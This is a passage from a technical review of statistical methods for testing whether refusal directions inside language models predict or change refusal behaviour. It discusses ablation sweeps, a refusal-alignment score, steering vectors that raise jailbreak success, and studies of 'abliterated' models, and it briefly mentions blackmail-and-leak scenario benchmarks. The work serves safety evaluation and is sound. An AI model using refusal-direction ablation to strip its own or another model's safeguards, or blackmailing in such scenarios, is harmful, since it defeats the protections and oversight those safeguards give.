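| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
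| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Three models are too few to establish the researchers' conclusion that directions with better AUROCs are more likely to affect behaviour. The interval for the smallest model is wide enough to include the effect found in the largest Qwen, so its result is inconclusive. The interval for Llama excludes an effect of that size, but 13% of its replies were degenerate both with and without ablation. The comparison does show that a direction can pass a reading test fixed in advance (here, an AUROC of 0.70) and still have no detectable effect when ablated.

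An evaluator should run separate layer sweeps for reading refusal and for changing it, and report the best layer for each. Intervening only at the best layer for reading could produce a false null result.

### Picking the best of 160 results

A sweep over 32 layers and 5 strengths contains 160 tests. If the intervention has no effect at any setting, about 8 of them will still have p-values below 0.05. (With the exact form of McNemar's test, the number would be somewhat lower, because that test is conservative when few prompts change.)

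These false positives can cluster on the grid. Neighbouring settings use the same prompts and similar vectors, so a chance effect at one layer often appears at the next. A cluster of significant results can therefore look like a range of settings where the intervention works, even when there is no real effect.

Choosing the largest effect also exaggerates its size. In the Qwen experiment, the paired standard error was 4.4 points. If 160 independent settings had that standard error and no true effect, the largest observed effect would average about 12 points. Jiang and colleagues observed an effect of 13.3 points. They didn't select it from a sweep of this size, but if they had, it would be little evidence of a true effect.

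The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0003 for 160 tests. Even if every changed prompt moved in the same direction, the exact test would need at least 13 changed prompts to reach that level, so the eight in the Qwen experiment would not be enough. The correction is valid for overlapping tests, but it is stricter than necessary because 160 similar settings are less likely to produce a false positive than 160 independent tests.

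Correcting for a few tests loses little statistical power. Jung and colleagues corrected for testing two signs at each strength but not for trying six strengths. Multiplying their p-values by six corrects for that, and the effects at the two highest strengths remain significant, with p below 0.006.

### Choosing on one set of prompts and testing on another

With enough prompts, the evaluator can avoid most of the problem by splitting them into two sets. They run the full sweep on one set, pick a layer and strength, and test only that setting on the other. This removes the selection bias, as held-out scoring of a direction does, so an ordinary paired test applies.

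Suresh and colleagues chose a layer and strength for each model using 250 questions, then fixed them and tested on 900 others. The two sets had no images in common, which serves the same purpose as keeping paraphrases of a request in the same set. If the chosen setting fails, the evaluator also has to avoid going back to pick another, since trying more settings on the test set means using it for selection.

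### Testing the largest effect in the sweep

When there are too few prompts to split, the evaluator can use a permutation test to account for picking the best result from the whole sweep. The test estimates how large that best result would usually be if the refusal direction were no different from the random one.

1. Calculate the difference between the refusal direction and the random direction at every setting, and record the largest.
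2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, exchange that prompt's results under the two directions at every setting at once.
3. Recalculate all 160 differences and record the largest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times, and count how often the largest shuffled difference is at least as big as the real one.

If each prompt's results are exchanged at all settings together, neighbouring settings stay similar, so the test doesn't treat them as independent. Suppose the best setting has an effect of 15 points and a p-value of 0.004 by itself. If 1,200 of 10,000 shuffled sweeps contain an effect of at least 15 points at any setting, the corrected p-value is 0.12. This accounts for the search over settings, but it still uses only one random direction for comparison. Repeating the sweep with several random directions addresses that.

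The same idea works for reading sweeps. Aamir and Bin Adil searched for capitulation signals in individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Their largest model had 1,920 heads. They shuffled the outcome labels 200 times and recorded the best AUROC over all heads each time. In 5% of the shuffles, the best head had an AUROC of at least 0.781 by chance. With the real labels, the best head scored 0.800, only slightly better.

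The threshold depended as much on the amount of data as on the number of heads. It was 0.742 in the smallest Qwen model, which had 336 heads but only 17 usable questions, and 0.649 in the smallest Llama model, which had 512 heads and 84 questions. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore have been strong evidence in the Llama model but unremarkable in the Qwen model.

### Reporting the whole surface

Neither correction shows where the effect occurs, so the evaluator should publish the results for every setting, ideally in a grid with layers on one axis and strengths on the other. Refusal, incoherent text and the random control should each have a separate grid. An effect that grows with strength, reverses when the strength changes sign and extends over several layers is more convincing than an effect in a single cell, as long as the random direction doesn't produce a similar pattern.

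The full grid can also reveal problems that aren't visible from the best setting alone. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer exceeded their individual thresholds for detecting capitulation, compared with 25% in the middle third of the model. The first layer has done too little processing to determine whether the model will give in. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute part of the signal to the wording of the users' objections, which differed between the cases they compared. The best head was in a later layer, so reporting it alone would not have revealed this problem.

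When a full grid is too large to repeat carefully, the evaluator should at least publish every follow-up test. Bourrel and colleagues ran an exploratory sweep and then repeated 22 selected settings. In nine of them, the interval for the change in recognition errors was entirely below zero, meaning fewer errors, but the largest improvement was only 0.68 percentage points, based on 36 recordings. They published all 22 results, including those where steering made recognition worse. They warned that nine in 22 does not estimate how often steering works, because they had chosen most of the settings for looking promising.

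## What comparisons across models have found

Sweeps and paired tests cover one model at a time. Huang and colleagues, who developed the Refusal Alignment Score (RAS), ran the most direct test of the cross-model claim.

### How the Refusal Alignment Score works

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so Huang and colleagues compared each model only with a reference model from the same family. They studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used the developer's official instruction-tuned release as the reference for each family. They estimated the reference's refusal direction at every layer from its activations at the last input token of 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts.

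They then ran other versions of the same model on the 11 harmful prompts and on 11 jailbreak versions of them. A model's raw alignment, $s$, is the cosine similarity between its activations and the reference's direction, averaged over both sets of prompts and a fixed range of layers that the researchers chose by eye.

Raw alignment can't be compared between model families. It is 0.242 for the Qwen reference and 0.009 for the Gemma reference, yet their attack success rates (ASR) are almost the same, at 23.6% and 23.0%. The researchers therefore calibrated the score on models whose ASR they had already measured, seven for Llama and five each for Gemma and Qwen.

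The calibration starts from the drop in alignment relative to the reference, $d = s_{\text{ref}} - s$. It divides the drop by $b$, the median drop among the family's calibration models with an ASR of at least 80%. A value of 1 is therefore a typical drop for a model that complies with most harmful requests. A multiplier $\gamma$ then makes the penalty larger in families where a given drop goes with a larger rise in ASR. An S-shaped function turns the result into a score from 0 to 100:

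$$\text{RAS} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{5(\gamma d / b \,-\, 0.75)}}$$

For example, one "uncensored" Llama version has a raw alignment of −0.103, compared with 0.238 for the reference, so the drop is 0.341. Dividing the drop by Llama's $b$ of 0.378 and multiplying by its $\gamma$ of 0.97 gives 0.87, and the RAS is about 35. The uncensored version's ASR is 63%. The reference has no drop, so its RAS is 97.7 regardless of its ASR.

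The numbers on this scale are partly arbitrary, so a RAS of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of refusal. Moving the centre of the S-curve away from 0.75 changed the held-out scores by up to 20 points on average but did not change their order.

### Results on 18 held-out models

Huang and colleagues tested the score on six more models from each family. They measured ASR with HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests in 11 categories, and compared RAS with 100 × (1 − ASR).

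| Held-out models | Pearson correlation (95% interval) | Spearman correlation (95% interval) | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6) | 0.926 (0.46 to 0.99) | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma (6) | 0.994 (0.94 to 1.00) | 0.771 (0.00 to 1.00) | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen (6) | 0.952 (0.62 to 0.99) | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| All 18 | 0.934 (0.83 to 0.98) | 0.851 (0.64 to 0.94) | 127 of 153 (83.0%) |

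The researchers fixed the directions, layers and calibration before scoring these models, so the outcome was held out. One Qwen target has the same name as a calibration model, but the paper says that the target and calibration sets do not overlap.

Calibration can't change how models rank within a family, because RAS always rises with raw alignment. Rankings within a family are therefore evidence about the internal measure itself. When two models come from different families, their order also depends on the calibration. RAS correctly ordered 88.9% of within-family pairs and 80.6% of cross-family pairs.

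The Gemma results show how a score can have a nearly perfect Pearson correlation and still rank models poorly. Three of the six Gemma targets have "abliterated" or "heretic" in their names, which mark models altered to refuse less. If those three have much higher ASRs than the others, a score that separates the two groups will have a Pearson correlation close to 1. Nine of the 15 pairs compare models from different groups. If RAS ordered all nine correctly, it ordered only three of the remaining six correctly, which is no better than guessing.

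The same concern applies to the full set of 18 targets, eight of which have names that mark them as uncensored or altered. If all eight have higher ASRs than the other ten, someone who knew only the names and guessed the order within each group would get about 76% of the pairs right, compared with 83% for RAS. Developers of abliterated models also deliberately weaken the representations linked to refusal, which is close to what RAS measures, so low scores for these models are unsurprising. Ranking models whose refusals have changed for other reasons is a harder test, and there is little evidence on whether RAS can do it.

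The study tests the cross-model claim only narrowly. All 18 models descend from three releases, so they are not 18 independent data points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't account for this shared ancestry. The results support using RAS to spot large losses of refusal among models related to a reference model. They don't show that RAS can rank models that have no common ancestor or that refuse at similar rates.

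### Models that the score gets wrong

Two calibration models don't fit the pattern, and neither is included in the held-out correlations. The first is Lexi-Uncensored-V2, the Llama version from the earlier comparison with Gemma, which had a positive alignment despite its ASR of 93.9%. Two other Llama versions with almost the same ASR had alignments of −0.155 and −0.115. Lexi's RAS would be about 68 under the published calibration, so an evaluator who tested only the lowest-scoring models could easily miss it.

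The second is a Gemma model fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Its alignment was lower than the official release's (−0.026 compared with 0.037), but so was its ASR (7.6% compared with 23.0%). It is the safer model on this benchmark, yet its RAS would be about 86, below the 97.7 that the reference receives automatically. Because RAS is defined by similarity to a reference, any departure from the reference lowers it, including an improvement that moves the activations in another direction.

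Among the held-out models, Aion-RP, a version of Llama, had a much higher RAS than expected from its ASR. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model might start to comply partway through its replies, or that the two sets of prompts differ too much, but they can't tell which.

### What the speed advantage leaves out

RAS is fast because the model only has to process the prompts. Scoring five models from each family, including setup, took 907 seconds for Llama, 561 for Qwen and 392 for Gemma. Measuring ASR took from 3.2 times as long (Llama) to 80.5 times as long (Gemma). For a single Llama model, RAS was only slightly faster, taking 545 seconds compared with 572 for ASR.

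These times exclude choosing the layers by hand and making the six to eight ASR measurements that each family needs for its reference and calibration models. If each measurement takes as long as it does for a target, RAS saves time only from the seventh target onward for Gemma and Qwen, and from the eleventh for Llama. An evaluator starting from scratch with six targets per family, as in this study, would have finished sooner by measuring ASR directly.

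The choice of prompts is a smaller concern, because four other sets of 33 prompts gave similar directions for the Llama reference, with an average cosine of 0.939 between sets. The researchers did not check whether the ranking of the held-out models stayed the same with those prompts.

### Overlap with the refusal direction and the side effects of steering

RAS measures how a model's activations line up with a refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that developers might add to a model for purposes other than changing refusal. They built nine steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination and openness, and measured whether adding them changed ASR on JailbreakBench.

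The vectors' effects on ASR ranged from a decrease of 50 percentage points to an increase of 57. A vector's purpose was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised ASR, as one might expect, but so did steering towards openness. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it.

The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each of the nine vectors, Li and colleagues calculated how fast ASR rose or fell as they increased the vector's strength, then correlated this slope with the cosine. A negative correlation means that vectors pointing along the refusal direction reduced ASR and those pointing against it increased it. They used plain requests and two simple jailbreak templates.

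| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

The correlation is strong in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is the smallest Qwen model with the first template, where steering changed ASR by only 1.4 points on average, compared with 13.5 points in the 7B model. That left little variation for the cosine to predict, so this case is weak evidence against the pattern. But each correlation uses only nine vectors, so even a correlation of −0.92 has a 95% interval of about −0.98 to −0.66.

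To test whether the overlap caused the changes, the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered the models again. The average change in ASR shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap accounts for some of the effect, but most of it remained. The rest of each vector might act on other refusal directions, or later layers might recreate the removed part. A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction can therefore predict its effect very well even if that direction accounts for only a small part of the effect.

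In the Qwen models, a vector pointing against the refusal direction also reduced refusals of harmless requests, and one pointing along it sharply increased them.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. With the first template, the same difference in cosine went with a change in ASR about 1.5 times as large in the 32B Qwen model as in the 7B one. Plain requests showed no clear trend with size. They also set steering strength as a multiple of each raw vector, not as a fraction of the activation norm, so the steering may not have been equally strong across models.

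This study tests the intervention claim in six models from three families. Four of the models are Qwen models of different sizes. Every correlation compares vectors within one model, so none shows that a model with a stronger refusal signal refuses more. The researchers kept the benchmark prompts out of the data for the refusal direction, but they did not hold out any vectors to test the fitted relationship.

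### Models trained in the same way

Released models differ in size, data and safety training, so it is hard to tell why their refusal signals differ. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences. They started with 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of pretraining text. Each of the three used a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, to make 150 models.

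They then sampled 20 replies from each model to 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal. Between two models built on the same base, these rates had an average correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same text, not much higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different text. Which prompts a model refuses therefore depends considerably on chance events in pretraining.

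The researchers first compared refusal directions in 12 models from three training runs on the same text. Directions from models that shared a base had an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Directions from different runs averaged −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. Even near-identical training gives models unrelated coordinates, so a score like RAS depends on the reference model and its targets sharing an ancestor.

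The directions still had much the same function. Removing a model's own direction more than tripled its compliance with plain harmful requests in 11 of the 12 models and nearly tripled it in the other. Removing another run's direction had almost no effect until the researchers rotated it to match the model's coordinates. Removing the rotated direction had, on average, about 90% of the effect of removing the model's own, but only 43% in one model.

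### Do runs that refuse different prompts also differ internally?

Chang and colleagues measured each model's projections on its own refusal direction, which avoids the coordinate problem. They then asked whether, when two models disagree about a prompt, the model with the relatively larger projection is the one that refuses more. For models A and B, they calculated

$$\text{link} = -\,\text{corr}\big(p_A - p_B,\; v_A - v_B\big)$$

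across prompts, where $p$ is the projection and $v$ is the share of replies that were not refusals. Subtracting removes whatever makes a prompt hard or easy for both models. A link of 1 would mean that the difference in projections fully accounts for the difference in refusals, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated.

The link between the projection and refusal depended on where the projection was read. In the 12 models, the link was 0.36 at one fixed layer and position, but 0.10 at the layer and position that worked best for removing refusal in each model. At the last token in the later layers, it was about 0.6. These results support choosing the reading layer separately from the intervention layer.

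The researchers then fixed layer 13 and the last token in advance and tested that choice on 72 new models, one from each pretraining run on the other 24 collections of text. The correlation was 0.575 (95% interval over prompts, 0.569 to 0.581), which accounts for about a third of the variance in the models' refusals. It was at least 0.5 for 21 of the 24 collections. Controlling for an early readout of the model's first output token lowered the correlation only to 0.528, so the projection was not just measuring that token.

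An intervention produced a similar result. On each prompt, the researchers adjusted one model's projection to match that of a model from another run, with both measured in standard deviations. This raised the correlation between the two models' refusal patterns from about 0.82 to about 0.90. Models that share a base reach about 0.98, so the change closed about half of the gap (48% before rounding). When the researchers assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the two models' patterns became less similar than before the intervention. This is good evidence that the projection accounts for part, but not all, of why the runs refuse different prompts.

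A harmfulness direction was much less useful as a comparison. In 71 of the 75 runs, the final token of the instruction explained 97% to 99% of the variation in projections onto it. The direction may largely reflect punctuation, because most of the harmful instructions used to estimate it ended in a word and most of the harmless ones did not. Other studies that measure harmfulness at the last instruction token could have the same problem unless their harmful and harmless prompts end the same way.

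This study has far more independent models than the other two, because every base model comes from its own pretraining run. The outcome was also held out in the test on 72 models. But all of the models are small, and the automated judge labelled many refusals as compliance. The average non-refusal rate was 53% by the judge's labels and 28% after a correction based on human labels. With a second judge, the link in the 12 models was 0.32 instead of 0.36.

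The link also doesn't test whether models with stronger signals refuse more overall. A correlation ignores constant differences, so raising model A's projection relative to model B's by the same amount on every prompt would not change the link. The study provides evidence for the prompt-level and intervention claims, and extends the prompt-level claim to differences between models on particular prompts, but it leaves open the claim about overall refusal rates.

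The study shows that one model can be an unreliable stand-in for its training data. In 23% of comparisons between two collections of text, ranking them by the average non-refusal rate of one model from each gave the reverse of the ranking from all six models per collection.

### How the wording of refusals may shape the signal

Differences in safety training could also make the same internal measurement mean different things in different models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) examines this in OLMo 2 1B, whose post-training Chang and colleagues largely copied. Labunets argues that the refusal direction comes partly from training the model to produce the first token of a refusal. If most refusals in the training data start with the same words, training pushes the activations for many different harmful prompts in a similar direction.

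The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values measure how much the rows of the matrix extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A stable rank of 1 means that all the rows lie along one of these directions. For the matrix that records the first token of each refusal in the training data, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four opening tokens.

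Labunets reports that more varied refusal openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the activation changes, and that ablating a single direction then removed less of the model's refusal behaviour. Two models with the same refusal rate could therefore respond differently to the same ablation because their training data phrased refusals differently, which would complicate any ranking of models by a single direction. This evidence bears on the intervention claim, but it comes from a case study of one model, including fine-tuning experiments on it, so it can't show how much the wording of refusals contributes to differences between released models.

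## Analysing a correlation across models

Huang et al., Li et al. and Chang et al. do not establish whether unrelated models with stronger refusal signals refuse more overall. The correlation between models' average internal scores and their refusal rates is easy to compute, but its uncertainty is often much larger than one would expect from the number of prompts.

### A thousand prompts on six models are six data points

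For $n$ models, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is model $i$'s average internal score and $y_i$ is its refusal rate or ASR. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. It is less sensitive to one extreme model and doesn't assume a straight line, but it ignores how far apart the models are. Reporting both is useful because a large difference between them usually means that a few extreme models have a strong influence on the Pearson value.

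The Fisher interval starts by transforming the correlation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Converting both ends back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives the 95% interval. If an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts on each of six models and finds a correlation of 0.9, the interval with $n = 6$ is 0.33 to 0.99. Wrongly using the 6,000 replies as $n$ would give 0.895 to 0.905. Running more prompts makes each model's refusal rate more precise but provides no information about models outside the six.

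The same transformation gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $\rho$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^2 + 3$$

Detecting a true correlation of 0.8 requires about 10 independent models, 0.5 requires about 29, and 0.3 requires about 85. Six models per family, as in the test of RAS, are enough to detect only very strong relationships within a family.

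*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correlation across a small number of models can mislead. The paper compares several safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. Across seven models, the ability to recognise harmless behaviour on one benchmark had a Spearman correlation of −0.64 with safety on another, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An approximate Fisher interval for the original seven-model correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.22, which includes zero.

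### A reanalysis of 20 published models

Huang and colleagues publish the raw alignment and ASR values for the three reference models and 17 calibration models used for RAS. The correlations below are new calculations from those rounded values. The expected correlation is negative because models with stronger alignment should comply less.

Ten of the 20 models have "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and the other ten, including the references, do not.

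| Models | Number | Pearson | Fisher interval | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | −0.76 | −0.90 to −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Labelled uncensored or abliterated | 10 | −0.17 | −0.72 to +0.51 | −0.20 |
| Not labelled | 10 | −0.23 | −0.75 to +0.47 | −0.02 |
| Not labelled, family averages subtracted | 10 | −0.67 | −0.93 to +0.07 | −0.61 |

(The last interval uses $n - 5$ instead of $n - 3$, because subtracting three family averages instead of one overall average uses up the information in two more models.)

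The correlation is strong over all 20 models but weak within each half. The unlabelled models average 0.11 in alignment and 23% in ASR, while the labelled ones average −0.11 and 90%. As with the held-out Gemma models, two groups this far apart are enough to produce a strong correlation. The label alone, coded as 0 or 1, correlates with ASR at 0.95, so on these 20 models the name predicts ASR better than the activations do.

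Including so many altered models makes the correlation of −0.76 look more informative about ordinary models than it is. The correlation isn't spurious, though, because alignment is lower in the altered models.

For the ten unlabelled models, the weak correlation comes largely from differences between families.

| Family | Unlabelled models | Average alignment | Average ASR | Correlation within family |
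|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 0.113 | 21.8% | −0.81 |
| Gemma | 3 | −0.010 | 21.5% | +0.77 |
| Qwen | 3 | 0.225 | 26.3% | −1.00 |

Qwen has the highest average alignment and the highest average ASR, while Gemma's alignment is close to zero although its ASR is about the same as Llama's. These differences between families hide the relationship within the Llama and Qwen families. Subtracting each family's averages from its models' values removes the differences, and the correlation strengthens from −0.23 to −0.67. Huang and colleagues calibrate RAS separately for each family for the same reason.

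Subtracting each family's average doesn't remove differences in spread. The alignments of the three Gemma models span 0.044, compared with 0.189 for Llama and 0.168 for Qwen, so Gemma has little influence on the correlation of −0.67. Also rescaling every family to the same standard deviation weakens the correlation to −0.41. Either choice is defensible, so the evaluator needs to choose before seeing the results.

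The correlations within single families are too uncertain to interpret alone. With only three points, two unrelated, normally distributed variables have a correlation of at least 0.77, positive or negative, about 44% of the time. Gemma's reversal is therefore weak evidence that alignment works the other way round in that family, and Qwen's apparently perfect correlation is weak evidence too. The reversal depends on the version fine-tuned on reasoning examples, which RAS also gets wrong. Without that version, the combined within-family correlation would be −0.87, but dropping a model because it doesn't fit would be selecting the result.

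These calculations probably make the score look somewhat better than it is, because Huang and colleagues chose the layers partly by how well they separated these same calibration models. If ten independent layer ranges had no relationship with ASR across ten models, the strongest correlation in the expected direction would still average about 0.5 in size. Real layer ranges overlap, so the bias is likely to be smaller. The 18 held-out models avoid this bias, but not the problem of extreme groups.

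### Models with shared ancestors

The Fisher interval assumes that the models are independent. Descendants of the same release violate this assumption because they inherit much of the original's activations and safety training, so they tend to have similar internal scores and refusal rates.

In the same paper, Huang and colleagues also scored the Llama reference and 12 versions of it in which they had weakened refusal step by step. Across these 13 versions, the correlation between alignment and ASR, again calculated for this report, is −0.98, and a Fisher interval with $n = 13$ would run from −0.99 to −0.94. But the 13 versions are one model altered to different degrees, so they show only that the two measurements change together under this alteration in this model. In a cross-model analysis, they would add close to one independent data point.

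In less extreme cases, the loss depends on how much the families differ. If there are $m$ models in each family, and family membership accounts for a share $\rho_x$ of the variance in the internal score and $\rho_y$ of the variance in refusal, chance correlations have a variance about

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y$$

times as large as independent models would give. For 18 models in three families of six, with both shares at 0.7, the factor is 3.45. The 18 models are then about as informative as five independent ones.

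One way to deal with this is to include a family effect, either by subtracting each family's average or by adding an indicator for each family to a regression. The comparison then uses only differences between related models. This tests a narrower claim than the original, because it can't show whether the score correctly ranks a Llama model against a Gemma model.

Leaving out one family at a time shows how much a result depends on any single family. For all 20 models in the reanalysis, the correlation stays between −0.71 and −0.84. For the ten unlabelled models with family averages subtracted, the correlation ranges from −0.49 without Qwen to −0.89 without Gemma. The first result looks stable partly because every family contains both altered and unaltered models, and leaving out one family can't reveal a problem that all of them share.

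A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming a normal distribution. The evaluator shuffles the ASRs among the models within each family, never between families, and recalculates the correlation. The ten unlabelled models allow 4! × 3! × 3! = 864 arrangements. In 27 of them, the correlation is at least as negative as the observed one, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. Including positive correlations that are at least as strong raises the count to 60 and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.07. The evidence for a relationship within families is therefore only suggestive, even before allowing for the choice of layers.

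Shuffling is valid only if the models in a family are interchangeable when the score is unrelated to refusal. Two models fine-tuned from the same descendant are more alike than two that share only the original release, so they should be kept together in the shuffle or counted as one model. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues did not calculate a permutation p-value for differences between developers.

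They resampled whole developers instead. Their strongest result was a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between two measures of harmful compliance, after adjusting for capability. A Fisher interval that treats the models as independent would be about 0.38–0.89. Resampling the eight developers widened the interval to 0.17–0.97. Even that interval is approximate with only eight groups, and three families would be too few for this bootstrap to be useful.

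Linguists have the same problem when they compare related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes giving each language family its own intercept, much like an effect for each model family, and notes that this captures only part of the shared ancestry because it ignores the structure inside families. The alternative is to model the family tree directly, so that languages that split recently count as more alike, but trees built from language data usually can't span several families. Evaluators could draw the recent branches of a model tree more easily, because released models often come with a record of which model they were fine-tuned from. However, that record doesn't show which separately trained models learned from the same data.

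### Capability as a rival explanation

More capable models may have clearer internal signals and also different refusal rates. If so, signal clarity and refusal rate could be correlated even if an evaluator would learn nothing from the signal beyond what a general capability test would show.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position along it as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

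Correlations with capability varied widely. They were as high as 0.82 for some older tests of robustness to misleading text. For resistance to jailbreaks, they were negative, at −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people and −0.43 and −0.28 for two automated attacks. More capable models in this sample were therefore somewhat easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, only the −0.43 among these three has an approximate interval that excludes zero. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the sign may be different for newer ones.

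Later evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.08 between capability and jailbreak resistance in 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 after expanding the sample to 41, though the interval for the change included zero. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 in the original 21 models but +0.07 in the 19 added later. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on several benchmarks, more capable models were more vulnerable to attack or more likely to misbehave without one. An evaluator therefore can't predict which way capability will bias a comparison, and has to measure capability in the same models.

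The partial correlation adjusts for it. With internal score $x$, refusal rate $y$ and capability $c$,

$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xc}^2)(1 - r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Suppose the score and refusal have a correlation of 0.6, and capability has a correlation of 0.7 with each. The partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.11 / 0.51, or about 0.22, so most of the apparent relationship could come from capability. Capability can also mask a relationship. If the score and refusal have a correlation of 0.3, and capability has correlations of 0.5 with the score and −0.4 with refusal, the partial correlation is 0.63.

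Wang and colleagues used a rank version of this method. They ranked the models on all three measures, used the capability ranks to predict each of the other two, and correlated the residuals. Each variable controlled for reduces the effective sample size by about one, so the Fisher interval here has $n - 4$ under the square root. They estimated that with about 19 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it was at least 0.62. Their null results therefore don't rule out smaller correlations that would matter in practice.

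Adjusting for capability removes only part of the confounding if the capability measure is imperfect. Wang and colleagues used two tests of knowledge and reasoning, which don't measure planning or tool use. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the most favourable partial correlation would be another form of selection.

A correlation with capability also doesn't show how large the differences are. A comment on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a forum post about *Safetywashing*, points out that if safety benchmark scores vary little between models, capability can explain most of that variation and still leave plenty of room for targeted safety work. Evaluators should therefore report the slope as well as the correlation, because a score that tracks refusal closely over a range of two percentage points has little practical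 use.

### How measurement noise weakens the correlation

Noise in either measurement usually pulls the correlation towards zero. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences between them. If the errors in the two measurements are independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

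With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.7 for the internal score and 0.9 for the refusal rate, the observed correlation would be about 0.635. Detecting it would take about 17 independent models, instead of the 10 needed to detect a correlation of 0.8.

Reliability depends on how much the models differ as well as on the number of prompts. Suppose each model is tested on 100 prompts. If the models' true refusal rates average about 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the sampling error is about 5 points and the reliability is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.90. If the rates average about 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the sampling error falls to about 2.2 points, but the reliability is only about 0.46. A correlation can therefore be hard to detect when all the models refuse nearly every request, even though each refusal rate is measured more precisely.

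Wang and colleagues saw a change in this direction. With a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the partial correlation between the two compliance measures was 0.50. When they averaged over three templates, no model was at the ceiling and the correlation rose to 0.72. Averaging also reduces noise and changes what the test covers, so moving models off the ceiling may not explain the whole increase.

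The calculation with 100 prompts somewhat overstates how much sampling error weakens the correlation if every model receives the same prompts. Miller notes that even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are hard, so an unusually difficult set of prompts shifts all the refusal rates in the same direction. This shared shift hardly affects the correlation, because only error that differs between models weakens it.

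The evaluator can estimate this part by splitting the prompts into random halves, calculating each model's refusal rate on each half, and correlating the two rates across models. If the correlation between halves is $h$, the reliability of the full set is about $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.82 implies a reliability of 0.90. The same method works for the internal score, but the evaluator should re-estimate the direction from separate prompts for each half. Otherwise both halves share the same error in the estimated direction, and the score looks more reliable than it is.

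Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula corrects it for random error only. The interval has to be divided by the same number, so an interval that included zero still does. If a judge makes more mistakes on one family's style of refusal, the errors can strengthen or reverse a correlation between families, and splitting the prompts will not reveal this because both halves contain the same bias.

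### Carrying prompt-level error up to the model level

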